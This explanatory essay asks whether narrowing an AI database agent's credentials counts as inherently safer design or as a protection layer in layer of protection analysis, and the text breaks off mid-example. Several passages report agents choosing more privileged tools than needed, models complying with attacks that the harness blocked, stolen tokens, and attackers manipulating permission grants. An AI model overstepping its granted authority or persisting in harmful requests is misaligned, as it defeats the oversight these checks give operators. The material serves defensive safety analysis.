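# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents: inherently safer design or a protection layer?

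## How layer of protection analysis works, and what an agent's credentials do

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method chemical engineers use to estimate how often a particular accident will happen. The engineer takes the frequency of the event that starts the accident and multiplies it by the chance that each safeguard fails. Least privilege is a computer security principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task needs. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a code repository or a database. Its credential, which may be a token, key, password or role, determines what it may do in each of those systems. Applying least privilege to an agent means narrowing that credential. This is a common way to make agents safer, but it is not obvious where it belongs in a LOPA.

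Suppose a company has an agent maintain its production database, which holds customers' orders and accounts. The agent looks for slow queries, reports on disk space and checks that the nightly backup finished. Occasionally it changes the structure of a table or deletes expired records. For its first months it connects under a role with full rights. Then an engineer restricts it to a read-only role for most tasks and keeps a second role with write access for the few tasks that need to write. Both before and after the change, the accident to avoid is the agent deleting customer records, perhaps because it misread a request or mistook the production database for a test copy.

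Engineers could classify a read-only role as either a safeguard or an inherently safer design. One could call it a safeguard because the agent may still send a delete command, which the database will refuse, and that refusal deserves credit like any other barrier. Another could answer that an agent on a read-only task has no power to delete anything, so the company now runs a different system with fewer possible accidents, which process engineers would call an inherently safer design. Both accounts sound right, but they put the restriction in different places in the calculation, so an analyst who accepts both may take credit for it twice.

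### From a cause to a frequency

A chemical plant usually has several safeguards against any one accident, such as control systems, automatic shutdowns, relief valves, dikes and operators who respond to alarms. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method, companies sometimes let the loudest or most persistent person decide how many safeguards were enough. Several companies developed a numerical procedure during the 1990s, and the textbook gave the industry a common version. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of its principal authors, now estimate that engineers have probably carried out several million layer of protection analyses.

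A LOPA deals with one *scenario* at a time, which is one cause paired with one harmful consequence. A tank overflowing because a level controller failed and a tank overflowing because an operator opened the wrong valve are two scenarios, since a safeguard that stops the first may not stop the second. According to *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), engineers generally use the method after a broader hazard review has found a scenario whose safeguards need a closer look.

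The cause is the *initiating event*, which AIChE defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that sets the sequence going. The analyst estimates how many times a year it occurs. Next come the *independent protection layers*. Each is a device, system or action that can stop the scenario by itself, whatever the initiating event and the other layers do, and it must meet a list of criteria before an analyst may count it. Every layer has a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the scenario calls on it. The formula is then short:

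scenario frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Teaching material from Purdue University shows layer of protection analysis as a simplified event tree. Each layer is a fork, and if the layer works, the path leads to a harmless end. The accident happens only if every layer fails.

An example is a reactor that needs constant cooling and has an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. The figures for the cooling and the shutdown are assumed for illustration. The relief valve's figure is the one *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives for a good single valve.

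- Cooling fails: 0.1 times per year.
- The shutdown fails on demand: 0.1. The relief valve fails on demand: 0.01.
- The vessel ruptures: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in ten thousand years.

The company compares the result with a risk target it set in advance. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) recommends limits of 0.001 per year for an accident that could kill one person and 0.0001 per year for one that could kill several. The reactor just meets the stricter limit. If it did not, the company would need another layer, a better layer or a less frequent initiating event.

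The relief valve's failure probability can easily be higher than 0.01. Many plants fit a hand-operated block valve beside the relief valve so that maintenance crews can isolate it, and if someone leaves the block valve closed, the relief valve provides no protection. In studies that several companies shared with the committee for a later handbook, crews had left block valves closed in about 1 to 4 per cent of cases, even though a tag marked the valve as sealed open. The committee set the failure probability for this arrangement at 0.1 until the site can prove a lower figure. This raises the reactor's accident frequency tenfold, to 0.001 per year, even if the relief valve itself is unchanged. Bridges and colleagues stress that a layer's failure probability has to account for everything that can stop the layer from working, including human mistakes around it.

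The multiplication also requires the layers to fail independently. The chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. Independence makes that conditional probability equal to the second layer's ordinary PFD. If both layers read the same broken sensor, the conditional probability is close to 1, and the second layer adds almost no protection, whatever its rated PFD. Bridges and colleagues report that some organisations split one shutdown system into two on paper to lower the calculated failure probability, although the two halves still share a single logic unit. They write that LOPA cannot be used at all when layers are not independent, and that the analyst has to draw a full event tree or fault tree instead.

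Some companies add two more factors. An *enabling condition* is a state, neither a failure nor a safeguard, that must exist for the scenario to begin. For example, a plant that runs a dangerous reaction one month a year might multiply the frequency of its cooling failures by one twelfth. A *conditional modifier* is a probability that applies after the release, such as the chance that someone is nearby when a vessel bursts.

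scenario frequency = initiating event frequency × P(enabling condition) × PFD₁ × … × PFDₙ × P(conditional modifiers)

AIChE's guidance allows a credit like the one twelfth only where someone will find and correct a failure before the dangerous period starts. If a shutoff valve sticks open in June and nobody notices, it will still be stuck when the dangerous month arrives, so the eleven safe months provide no protection against that failure.

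Bridges and Dowell distrust both factors. Nobody tests or maintains an enabling condition the way a plant tests a relief valve, and changes at the plant can alter it without anyone updating the analysis. Also, a company's description of how severe an accident would be often already assumes that people are present or that the gas ignites, and an analyst who then multiplies by the chance of presence or ignition counts the same reduction twice. Around 2010 they advised the Center for Chemical Process Safety against publishing a book on these factors. The center went ahead, and Bridges joined the committee. He and his colleagues recall that he did so mainly to put warnings in the book.

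The database agent's read-only role could enter the longer formula at several points. An analyst could lower the initiating event frequency because fewer of the agent's mistakes can now start a deletion. The share of working time in which the agent holds the writing role looks like an enabling condition. The database's refusal of write commands looks like a protection layer, with its own failure probability. The counterpart of the stuck valve is a false belief about which database is live. An agent that forms this belief during a read-only task and keeps it in memory may carry it into the next task that can write.

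### From the model's request to the database

Choosing among those places requires knowing what refuses a request and when. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines some useful terms. A *permission* is one operation on one resource, such as deleting from the orders table. A *grant* is a decision that gives permissions, and a credential lets its holder use them. The *planner*, usually the language model inside a control loop, chooses which tools to call. In most current deployments, it has no advance information about how much authority each choice would need.

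The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, sets out the path a request takes. The *client* is the agent or its host application, as WorkOS (2026), a login software vendor, explains. The *tool server* provides the tools. A separate *authorisation server* issues the tokens, after obtaining the user's consent where needed.

MCP borrows this arrangement from OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people choose whether an application may read their calendar. An OAuth grant is permission from a user or an organisation for an application to act for them within stated limits. The authorisation server then issues a matching token. A *scope* is a label that goes with the token and names a set of operations, such as "read issues". A *role* is a named set of permissions in the system that holds the data. When a program connects under a role, the database looks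 up what that role may do.

When the database agent tries to delete a batch of records, the model produces text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The client turns this text into a web request and attaches the token, which it keeps in its own storage and must send with every request. The tool server checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired, and that the authorisation server issued it for this tool server. If the token fails any of these checks, the server rejects the request. If the token passes but its scope does not cover deletion, the server should return a "forbidden" error that names the scopes the operation needs.

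A client that acts for a user may be able to get past that error. Under the MCP rules, it should ask the authorisation server for a token with a wider scope and then try again. The user decides whether to allow this, and if they agree, the error only delays the deletion instead of stopping it. Users may well agree. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

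If the tool server accepts the request, the database makes its own check. The tool server is not allowed to pass the agent's token along, so it connects to the database with a different credential, and the database accepts or refuses the command according to that credential's role. This request therefore has two *enforcement points*, components that accept or refuse a request according to the credential presented. A company that says it "made the agent read-only" could have restricted access at either one. If the engineer narrows only the scope of the agent's token and the tool server still connects with full rights, only the tool server's check can prevent the deletion. If the engineer narrows the database role, the database refuses the deletion even when the tool server allows it.

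Many setups have fewer checks than this. Authorisation is optional in MCP. A tool server that runs as a local program and communicates with the client through standard input and output skips the token procedure. It takes its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The role behind those credentials may then be the only restriction. Token storage is another weak point. The July 2026 revision of the rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that an attacker who obtains a token from the client's storage, or from a cache or log on the server, can send requests that look legitimate. No enforcement point will stop these requests, because the credential is genuine.

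A single credential also accounts for only part of what an agent can do. Parkinson and colleagues use the term *effective authority* for every operation the agent can cause at a given moment, through any credential or tool server it can reach. Their running example is a coding assistant on GitHub. With an older type of access token that carries the broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. A company can measure the authority it has issued, but that measurement misses the authority added by a forgotten key inside a tool. A read-only role therefore does little to limit the database agent if the agent can run a backup script on the same machine that contains an administrator's password.

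### What least privilege was meant to achieve

The engineer who cut the database role was following advice from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their glossary also describes the two kinds of check along the agent's path. An access control list is attached to an object and lists who may use it, and a database role works in much the same way. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access an object, which is roughly what a token is meant to be.

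They gave their reasons in the same paragraph, which the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reprints. The main one is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also minimizes interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. If a system has a mechanism that can act as a firewall, designers can use the principle to decide where to put it.

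These reasons correspond to different terms in the LOPA formula. Less damage is a milder consequence, which LOPA treats as a different scenario. Fewer unintended uses would lower the frequency of the initiating event. The firewall is a barrier, so it belongs among the protection layers. Saltzer and Schroeder had no need to separate these effects because they were not doing this kind of calculation. Their wording does separate the principle from the mechanism that enforces it, which helps with the database agent. Least privilege is the rule the engineer used to choose the role. A failure would come from the database's permission check or from the person who assigned the wrong role.

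### An analogy without failure rates

Applying LOPA to agents is an analogy, because the method was developed for equipment, whose faults do not adapt to get around a safeguard such as a relief valve. An agent that meets a refusal can try another tool, and one that has read an attacker's instructions may do so on purpose. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the planner and everything it reads as potentially adversarial. A new version of the model can also change how often the agent makes a given mistake, so an estimate from last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's.

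Agents also lack established failure rates. Chemical engineers have handbooks of values for valves, pumps and human errors, but Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts copy these values without checking them against their own plant. They add that even a site with twenty years of records may have too little history to claim a better figure for one of its control loops. Few agents have been in service for even a small part of that time.

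The existing figures don't give the number of harmful commands per year or the chance that a permission check lets one through. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30 per cent of cases, although a less privileged one would have done the job. They also propose weighting permissions, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but they state that the resulting score is not a probability of compromise or an estimate of loss.

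A company could easily measure some of the missing figures itself. About 300 independent demands in a row without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure probability is below 0.01. A tester can send a database 300 forbidden deletions in a few seconds, and the database will presumably refuse them all. But this is like testing a relief valve on a bench, which, as the example of the block valves showed, reveals little about whether the valve will work in service. The company would also need to know how often someone assigns the wrong role, forgets to withdraw the writing role after a task or leaves a second credential within reach. Finding those rates takes months of operation and honest records.

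LOPA can still help without them, because some calculation mistakes do not depend on the values used. Suppose a read-only role cuts the frequency of an accident to a fraction *r* of what it was. An analyst who enters that reduction in two places will report *r*² instead, which is too low for every *r* between 0 and 1.

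## Where process safety counts inherently safer design

Calling the database agent's read-only role an inherently safer design borrows a term from Trevor Kletz, who worked on safety at the British chemical company ICI. In the late 1970s, after a run of large accidents in the chemical industry, Kletz noticed that engineers in many fields sometimes removed or reduced a hazard instead of building controls around it. They had done so for years without recognising it as a common approach. According to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, Kletz named the approach in 1978 and developed methods for applying it to chemical plants.

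He had already given a lecture in 1977 titled "What you don't have, can't leak", as Ellis recalls in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*. The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is the usual illustration. A tank that stored a highly toxic intermediate came under too much pressure, several safeguards failed, and a cloud of gas escaped. Afterwards the operating company, Union Carbide, decided to reduce or eliminate this kind of storage at its similar plants worldwide, whereas better safeguards would have left the toxic inventory in place.

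Most process engineers would agree that such a change makes a plant safer, but published guidance has given several answers about where to enter it in a layer of protection analysis.

### Four strategies

*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) defines a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic, of a material or the conditions in which people use it, that can cause harm. Petrol is flammable and chlorine gas is toxic, and only a different material or different conditions can remove these hazards. An alarm or relief valve cannot. Engineers use four strategies to find such changes, and Hendershot illustrates each with examples.

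- *Minimise* means keeping less of the hazardous material. A European company used phosgene, a toxic gas, and stored many tons of it between the unit that made it and the process that consumed it. It developed a continuous unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it directly to the process, with no storage in between.
- *Substitute* means using a less hazardous material or reaction. Manufacturers used to make acrylate esters by a process that involved acetylene, carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and nickel carbonyl, a suspected carcinogen. Most now start from propylene, which is still flammable but brings fewer dangers with it.
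- *Moderate* means using the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water shortened the distance a dangerous cloud would travel after a leak, by a factor of up to ten.
- *Simplify* means removing complexity that leads people into mistakes. Hendershot's discussion of simplification ends with a company that made methyl acetate in a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. It redesigned the process to need only three columns, one of which also does the work of the reactor, and so got rid of a great deal of piping and instrumentation.

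Minimising, substituting and moderating mostly make an accident milder, while simplifying mostly makes it rarer. LOPA accounts for these two effects in different places. Making an accident milder may leave every factor in the formula unchanged and alter only the limit that the calculated frequency is compared with. Suppose a company's frequency limit for an accident that could kill one person is ten times higher than its limit for one that could kill several. If a smaller tank moves an accident from the more severe category to the milder one, the calculated frequency stays the same, but the limit becomes ten times higher.

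Layout can have a similar effect. Bridges and colleagues mention that the riskiest scenario for a packaged boiler was lighting the burner while the operator stood at the furnace front. Moving the operator's station doesn't make the burner misfire less often, but it means nobody is standing in front of the burner when it does.

### A strong vessel still contains the pressure

Hendershot ranks safety measures in four levels, with inherent measures at the top. *Inherent* measures eliminate a hazard or reduce it until its consequences are tolerable. *Passive* measures leave the hazard in place and control it without sensors or moving parts. *Active* measures detect a dangerous condition and respond to it, as when a level switch shuts the feed valve before a tank overflows. *Procedural* measures depend on people, such as an operator trained to stop the feeds and cool the reactor if it passes 75°C.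 Reliability usually decreases in that order, though Hendershot adds "not always".

His example of a passive measure is a vessel that can withstand 200 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), holding a reaction that could reach 120 psig if it ran out of control. The vessel needs no sensor, valve or operator. He calls it passive rather than inherently safer, even though an accident can hardly happen, because the reaction can still produce 120 psig and the vessel has to contain it.

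Ellis, who wrote the UK Energy Institute's guidance on inherent safety, classifies almost the same vessel differently. He compares a traditional design, which has a temperature trip and a relief system, with a vessel whose design pressure is above the highest credible pressure. He labels the stronger vessel "Elimination", the top category in his list.

Hendershot and Ellis agree on what the stronger vessel does but define the hazard differently. Hendershot means the pressure, which remains, while Ellis means the overpressure and rupture of the vessel, which the stronger design rules out. Ellis's wording fits a LOPA worksheet better because the worksheet starts from a consequence, which here is a rupture. Hendershot's wording is a useful reminder that the energy is still there if the steel corrodes.

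Such a vessel can have a large safety margin. Bridges and colleagues would not expect a catastrophic rupture until the pressure reaches three or four times the maximum allowable working pressure. If that maximum is 200 psig, the vessel should hold until at least 600 psig, five times the pressure the runaway reaction can produce. But they add that nobody knows how a vessel will respond to overpressure if its owner has not inspected and maintained it properly. An inherent change to the chemistry that made 120 psig unreachable would not depend on inspections in this way.

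Hendershot also insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Suppose a plant replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide, which is hot and pressurized enough to dissolve things as a liquid would. This removes the solvent's fire and toxicity hazards but adds high-pressure equipment that can rupture. In LOPA, credit for removing one hazard does not apply to scenarios involving another, so the analyst may remove the solvent fires from the list of scenarios but has to add the ruptures.

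### First-order and second-order changes

*Inherently Safer Design Analysis Approaches*, a set of worksheets available from the state of New Jersey, divides inherently safer changes into two orders. A *first-order* change eliminates a hazardous condition, while a *second-order* change only reduces it. Analysts using the worksheets are meant to look for first-order changes, then second-order ones, and finally layers of protection.

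One worksheet covers isobutane, a flammable gas stored in five large tanks and in two vessels near the unit that uses it. Eliminating the interim storage and running the process continuously would be a first-order change, because that storage would no longer exist. Removing one of the five large tanks would be second-order, because the other four would still hold isobutane. But the worksheet also labels narrowing the feed line from six inches to four as first-order, even though the line would still carry isobutane.

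Another worksheet concerns water entering a reactor, which might, in the worst credible case, cause a runaway reaction. The water can enter through three connections that operators use for washing. The worksheet recommends cutting these to one and classifies this as second-order, because removing equipment makes the event less likely. It also recommends a better washing procedure, in which operators check that the valve has closed. This too makes the event less likely, but the worksheet classifies it as a procedural safeguard. So a measure that makes an event less likely is inherently safer only if it does so by changing the plant itself, rather than by having people take more care with the same plant.

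A LOPA result alone would not show whether the plant removed connections or made them more reliable. Suppose each connection lets water in once in a hundred years. Three connections then give a frequency of 0.03 per year. Removing two of them would lower it to 0.01, but so would a better procedure that made each of the three let water in a third as often.

The example also shows that the bookkeeping depends on how an analyst divides up scenarios. An analyst who treats each connection as its own cause has three scenarios, strikes out two and leaves the third at 0.01. An analyst who treats "water enters during washing" as a single cause has one scenario and lowers its frequency from 0.03 to 0.01. Both describe the same pipework and get the same total, but the first records the change as eliminating scenarios and the second as making an initiating event less frequent.

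Sources also differ in their vocabulary. *A Conceptual Approach to the Evaluation of Layers of Protection* (2011), a conference abstract, uses "first order" only for eliminating a hazard, much as New Jersey does, but uses "second order" for the layers of protection that a company adds when a hazard remains. A relief valve could therefore count as a second-order solution under the abstract's definition, but it would fall outside inherent safety under the New Jersey worksheets.

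### Counting a design by its frequency

The clearest case for counting inherently safer design in the initiating event comes from another abstract at the same congress, *Inherently Safer Design – Not Only about Reducing Consequences!* (2011). It argues that a design can make an incident less likely while leaving its consequences unchanged, contrary to a common belief that inherently safer design only reduces consequences. According to the abstract, one can think of this in a LOPA as a lower initiating event frequency. The design does not add protection layers or make existing ones more reliable.

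Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, supports this view. Its definition, which Ellis reprints, allows that an inherently safer approach may reduce a hazard's "magnitude, severity, or likelihood of occurrence" through the fundamental design and layout. Ellis's own list describes simplification as a way of reducing likelihood.

Workshop slides from Chilworth Technology give the example of a batch reactor that can have a runaway reaction if an operator adds too much of one material. The designers put a small charge tank in front of the reactor, sized to hold exactly one correct charge. Any excess flows back to storage. A three-way valve lets the tank fill from storage or empty into the reactor, but never connects storage directly to the reactor. To cause a runaway, an operator would have to fill and empty the tank many times. A runaway would be just as violent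 as before, but it is now very hard to cause by accident.

Suppose, using invented figures, that operators used to overcharge the reactor once in ten years and that the charge tank reduces this to once in a thousand years. The reactor also has a shutdown that fails one time in ten and a relief valve that fails one time in a hundred.

- Before: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.
- After: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year.

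The number of layers is two in both lines, and only the initiating event has changed.

Another analyst could object that operators still lose track of the quantity once in ten years, and that the charge tank then keeps the mistake from reaching the reactor 99 times out of 100. This analyst would count the operator's slip as the initiating event and the tank as a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.01.

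- After, with the tank as a layer: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year.

The result is identical because factors can be multiplied in any order. The analysts differ only in where they start the accident sequence, one before the tank takes effect and one after.

Counting by frequency works less well for the 200 psig vessel. The scenario starts when cooling fails, and a thicker wall doesn't make that failure less likely. An analyst could redefine the initiating event as "pressure exceeds what the vessel can hold", but the scenario would then start very close to the accident. It seems more natural to credit the wall after the cooling has failed, and some guidance does this.

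### Counting a design as a layer

The 2001 textbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety supports more than one convention. Its list of protection layers for a typical chemical process begins with "the process design (including inherently safer concepts)", ahead of control systems and relief valves. Its index also lists process design under independent protection layers. But for early design work, the book recommends using LOPA to choose a design with lower initiating event frequencies, a lower consequence or better layers.

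Companies that credit process design may do so in different ways. An unsigned page on an automation forum, *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, describes two practices. Some companies assume that an inherently safer design makes certain scenarios impossible and remove them from the analysis. Others assign the design a failure probability above zero, reasoning that equipment can still fail in industrial use. The page leaves the choice to each organisation's method. It cites no source, so it is weak evidence of how common either practice is, but both are coherent ways to use the formula.

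The advance description of CCPS's *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, the handbook that followed the textbook, lists inherent safety as a category of protection layer but also defines it as something that eliminates a scenario or fundamentally reduces a hazard. Taken literally, this is awkward, because a scenario that no longer exists doesn't need a protection layer. A publisher's advance text is also a poor guide to what the finished book recommends.

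The most detailed treatment is in a draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety shutdown systems in the process industries. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces the draft's LOPA annex, dated November 2000. National committees still had to comment and vote on the draft, so it is evidence of the drafters' thinking at the time, not of the current rule.

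The annex's worksheet has a "general process design" column between the columns for the initiating event and the control system. It lists designs that make the accident less likely once an initiating cause has occurred. The annex's example is a jacketed pipe, where the jacket keeps the material from escaping if the inner pipe leaks. The column is under the general heading of protection layers, but layers that have passed the tests for independence go in a separate column.

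The worked example in the annex is a reactor that loses its cooling water, after which a plastic column connected to it could burst and start a fire. The worksheet multiplies these figures:

- Cooling water fails: 0.1 times per year.
- General process design: 0.1, for measures that make ignition less likely.
- Control system: 0.1.
- Alarm and operator response: 0.1.
- Restricted access to the area: 0.1.
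- Relief valve: 0.01.

The product is 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in ten million years. Without the process design factor, it would be once in a million years. The factor lowers the frequency in the same way as a protection layer's failure probability, whatever its column is called.

The annex also has a table of typical failure probabilities. It lists 10⁻⁴ or better for a vessel with a pressure rating above the maximum challenge from any internal or external source, and 10⁻² for a relief valve, so the vessel is given at least a hundred times as much credit. But the vessel's value applies only "if vessel integrity is maintained", which according to the table means that the owner understands the corrosion and has inspections and repairs in place.

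If cooling fails once in ten years, the strong vessel reduces the frequency of a rupture to 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or once in a hundred thousand years, without a shutdown or a relief valve. A company that records this number would probably build the same plant as one that removes the scenario from its worksheet and records no number. But the first company's worksheet has a line that depends on inspection, so someone may ask for the inspection records. When the second company removes the scenario, it also removes the written reason for inspecting the vessel.

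### Designs and the shutdown system a plant still needs

The draft annex also connects inherently safer design to how good a shutdown system must be. If the calculated frequency is above the company's limit, the team should consider inherently safer methods before it adds a shutdown system. If it finds a workable design change, it updates the worksheet and calculates the frequency again. Only if the result is still too high does the plant need the shutdown system, and its maximum failure probability follows from a division:

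required PFD = company limit ÷ frequency without the shutdown system

Suppose the limit is 0.00001 per year and the frequency without a shutdown is 0.002. The shutdown's failure probability can then be at most 0.005. The standard sorts these systems into bands called safety integrity levels, and 0.005 falls in level 2, which covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. If a design change cuts the frequency tenfold, to 0.0002, the failure probability can be up to 0.05, which falls in level 1 and is easier to achieve and maintain.

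This holds whether the analyst entered the tenfold reduction as a less frequent initiating event or as a design factor, because the division uses only the product of the two. The shutdown is no more reliable than before, but it now has to provide less risk reduction.

### What the conventions have in common

Counting an inherently safer design by its effect on the initiating event is therefore one established convention, not a universal rule. It suits designs that act before anything has gone wrong, like the charge tank, if the analyst starts the scenario with an actual overcharge. Giving the design its own factor suits those that act afterwards, like the jacketed pipe. Removing the scenario from the analysis is easiest to defend when the cause or the material has been eliminated, as with the two removed water connections.

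Under all the conventions, a physical change counts in only one place in each scenario. The draft annex therefore leaves ignition out of its final risk formula, because the process design column already covers it. Bridges and colleagues warn about severity categories that already assume ignition for the same reason.

A company that counts a design in the initiating event frequency, rather than as a protection layer, still has to justify the number. Bridges and colleagues require both initiating event frequencies and layers' failure probabilities to be defensible for the particular plant. They also require the company to maintain the equipment behind these values and to keep and audit records. They doubt that most companies have the records. In their view, an industry that reports its near misses properly would have 20 to 100 reports for every accident with losses, but the actual number is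 about two.

The choice of convention can change a decision even when the frequency comes out the same. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, some companies set their risk criteria as a required number of independent protection layers instead of a maximum frequency. If such a company requires three layers for the batch reactor with the charge tank, the reactor has three when the analyst counts the tank as a layer, provided it passes the tests for one, but only two when the analyst includes the tank in the initiating event. In the second case, the company has to buy another safeguard, even though the plant is equally safe either way.

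## Whether a narrow credential removes a hazard or blocks an action

An engineer who wants to call the database agent's read-only role an inherently safer design could argue from three premises.

- The hazard is the authority the agent holds, in this case its power to delete customer records.
- A permission that nobody granted is authority the agent doesn't have.
- Reducing the amount of a hazard that is present is minimising, one of the four strategies of inherently safer design.

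If all three conditions hold, the engineer who took away the agent's write permissions removed a hazard, as the phosgene company did with its storage tanks.

### Authority as an inventory

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) makes a similar argument. Noyan classes narrow permissions as prevention rather than detection, on the grounds that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however well it reasons or evades oversight. A monitor has to recognise a harmful request, and an attacker needs only one phrasing that it misses. Under a read-only role, the database refuses every deletion, whether or not anything recognises the request as harmful.

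Noyan also measures authority much as a chemical engineer measures an inventory. The study gives each of fifteen permissions a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. An agent with all fifteen has a total weight of 31, and each permission it loses lowers the total.

Kohnfelder (2022), in *Designing Secure Software*, explains least privilege with the workshop rule of unplugging a power saw before changing its blade. An unplugged saw won't start even if someone presses the switch, so the rule seems to remove a hazard. Kohnfelder also groups least privilege with other ways of minimising exposure, separately from defence in depth and from complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access. But another of Kohnfelder's examples is sudo, a command that lets an administrator run one instruction with full rights by typing an extra word and perhaps a password. Kohnfelder compares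 it to the glass cover over a fire alarm switch, which makes an accident less likely but leaves the alarm connected. A credential that follows least privilege could therefore resemble either the unplugged saw or the covered alarm.

AI safety researchers don't agree on a classification either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies limits on an agent's ability to influence the world as "avoiding hazardous capabilities", along with methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, list controls over an agent's access and tools among the "multiple layers of control" that safety requires. Neither work calculates accident frequencies, so these categories are weak evidence about where a credential belongs in a LOPA.

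### The records are still there

One could also argue that the hazard is the data. The company needs its customer records, and a single command can delete them. The engineer's change to the role didn't alter either fact. *Hierarchy of controls*, a software engineer's blog post, takes this view when it applies an industrial ranking of safety measures to software. Its example of elimination is deleting a long-unused table of sensitive data. This prevents theft, but it can't protect needed records from deletion, because deleting them is the loss the company wants to avoid.

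The hazard could also be the interface, because the database accepts a command that erases thousands of records in one step. The read-only role does not change the interface, but an engineer could change it so that a deletion only hides records for thirty days.

Hendershot's definition of a hazard covers the physical and chemical characteristics of a material and its conditions of use, and both sides can appeal to it. Someone who sees the data as the hazard can compare the role to the deck of a rotary lawn mower, which keeps hands and feet away from a blade that still spins. Hendershot calls the deck a passive guard, and his inherently safer alternative is a string trimmer, which has no blade. Someone who sees the agent's authority as the hazard can reply that a read-only connection changes the conditions of use, as diluting ammonia does. But a permission is neither physical nor chemical,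 so the definition doesn't settle which side is right.

A practitioner's article, *The Hierarchy of Remediation*, uses the same industrial ranking and counts retiring inactive accounts as elimination, the top level. Access control lists are engineering controls, two levels down. Least privilege is an administrative control, one level below that, although the article says it should be enforced technically wherever possible. If the engineer retired the old full-rights account, set up the read-only role and wrote a rule about who may use it, those steps would fall at three different levels.

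### An absent permission depends on a working check

Treating an ungranted permission as absent authority overlooks a difference between authority and a hazardous chemical such as phosgene. Phosgene that a company never makes can't leak, whatever happens to the valves. An agent lacks the authority to delete records only in the sense that the database will reject the command if it tries. If a bug lets one kind of command skip the permission check, the agent can delete the records anyway.

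The formal model in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) leaves out the possibility that an agent will keep attempting an action it can't complete. The model defines an agent's goals as whatever it can reach by combining its capabilities, so when a tool becomes unavailable, the goals that need it drop out. Deleting records would no longer be among the read-only agent's goals under this model, but a real agent may still try to delete them. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports one configuration in which the language model complied with the attack every time and the agent software never carried it out. The paper calls compliance and execution independent events. One configuration with rates of 100 and 0 per cent can't establish independence in LOPA's statistical sense, but it does show that harmful requests can continue when none succeeds.

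Noyan's remark about credentials absent from the agent's context also needs qualifying, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised, destructive operation. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, where they test their own company's vault, which adds the credential to a request outside the agent's reach. Code in their test made an authenticated request to GitHub, and the credential appeared in none of the places they checked. They call the exposure of secrets in prompts and logs "eliminable by construction". In their ratings, which are expert judgments and not probabilities, the vault lowered the score for an agent finding a credential in its surroundings from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges only fell from 20 to 15. The authority is absent only if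 the agent and every component that acts for it lack it.

Whether a permission is absent from a credential also depends on how permissions are granted. In Noyan's design, a small language model reads each task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. At one setting, it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 per cent of test tasks. Noyan warns that an attacker who can alter the description can make the model grant more permissions than the task needs.

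### How far the role minimises

If authority is the hazard and the read-only role reduces it, then Hendershot's ideal for minimising applies, which is that releasing the whole inventory would do no significant damage. For a credential, the equivalent of a full release is the agent using every permission it holds on every record. With the read-only role, the agent could not delete any records, but it could still read every customer's orders and, if it has a tool that sends messages, pass them on. The role therefore minimises the agent's authority to delete records without limiting its ability to disclose them.

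Other people and programs in the company can still delete records, but the agent's narrow role can still count as minimising the hazard. One of Hendershot's examples of minimising is a company that used ethylene oxide and built its new plant beside the plant that made it. The new plant received the material by pipeline, so it no longer had to be transported or stored, although the neighbouring plant still made it. The comparison holds only if the agent can't regain the authority to delete by itself. If it can switch to the writing role at any time, the hazard remains and the narrow role only blocks an action.

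### Two ways of drawing the initiating event

To fill in a LOPA worksheet, an analyst has to decide where the accident starts, as with the charge tank, but doesn't have to decide where the hazard is.

This example uses invented figures and assumes that the database's check never fails. During tasks for which the agent should have the read-only role, it wrongly tries to delete records twice a year. In one case in a hundred, someone has assigned it the writing role by mistake.

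- The initiating event is "the agent sends a wrongful delete request". This happens 2 times a year, whatever role the agent has. The role takes effect afterwards, when the database refuses 99 requests in 100. The loss frequency is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year.
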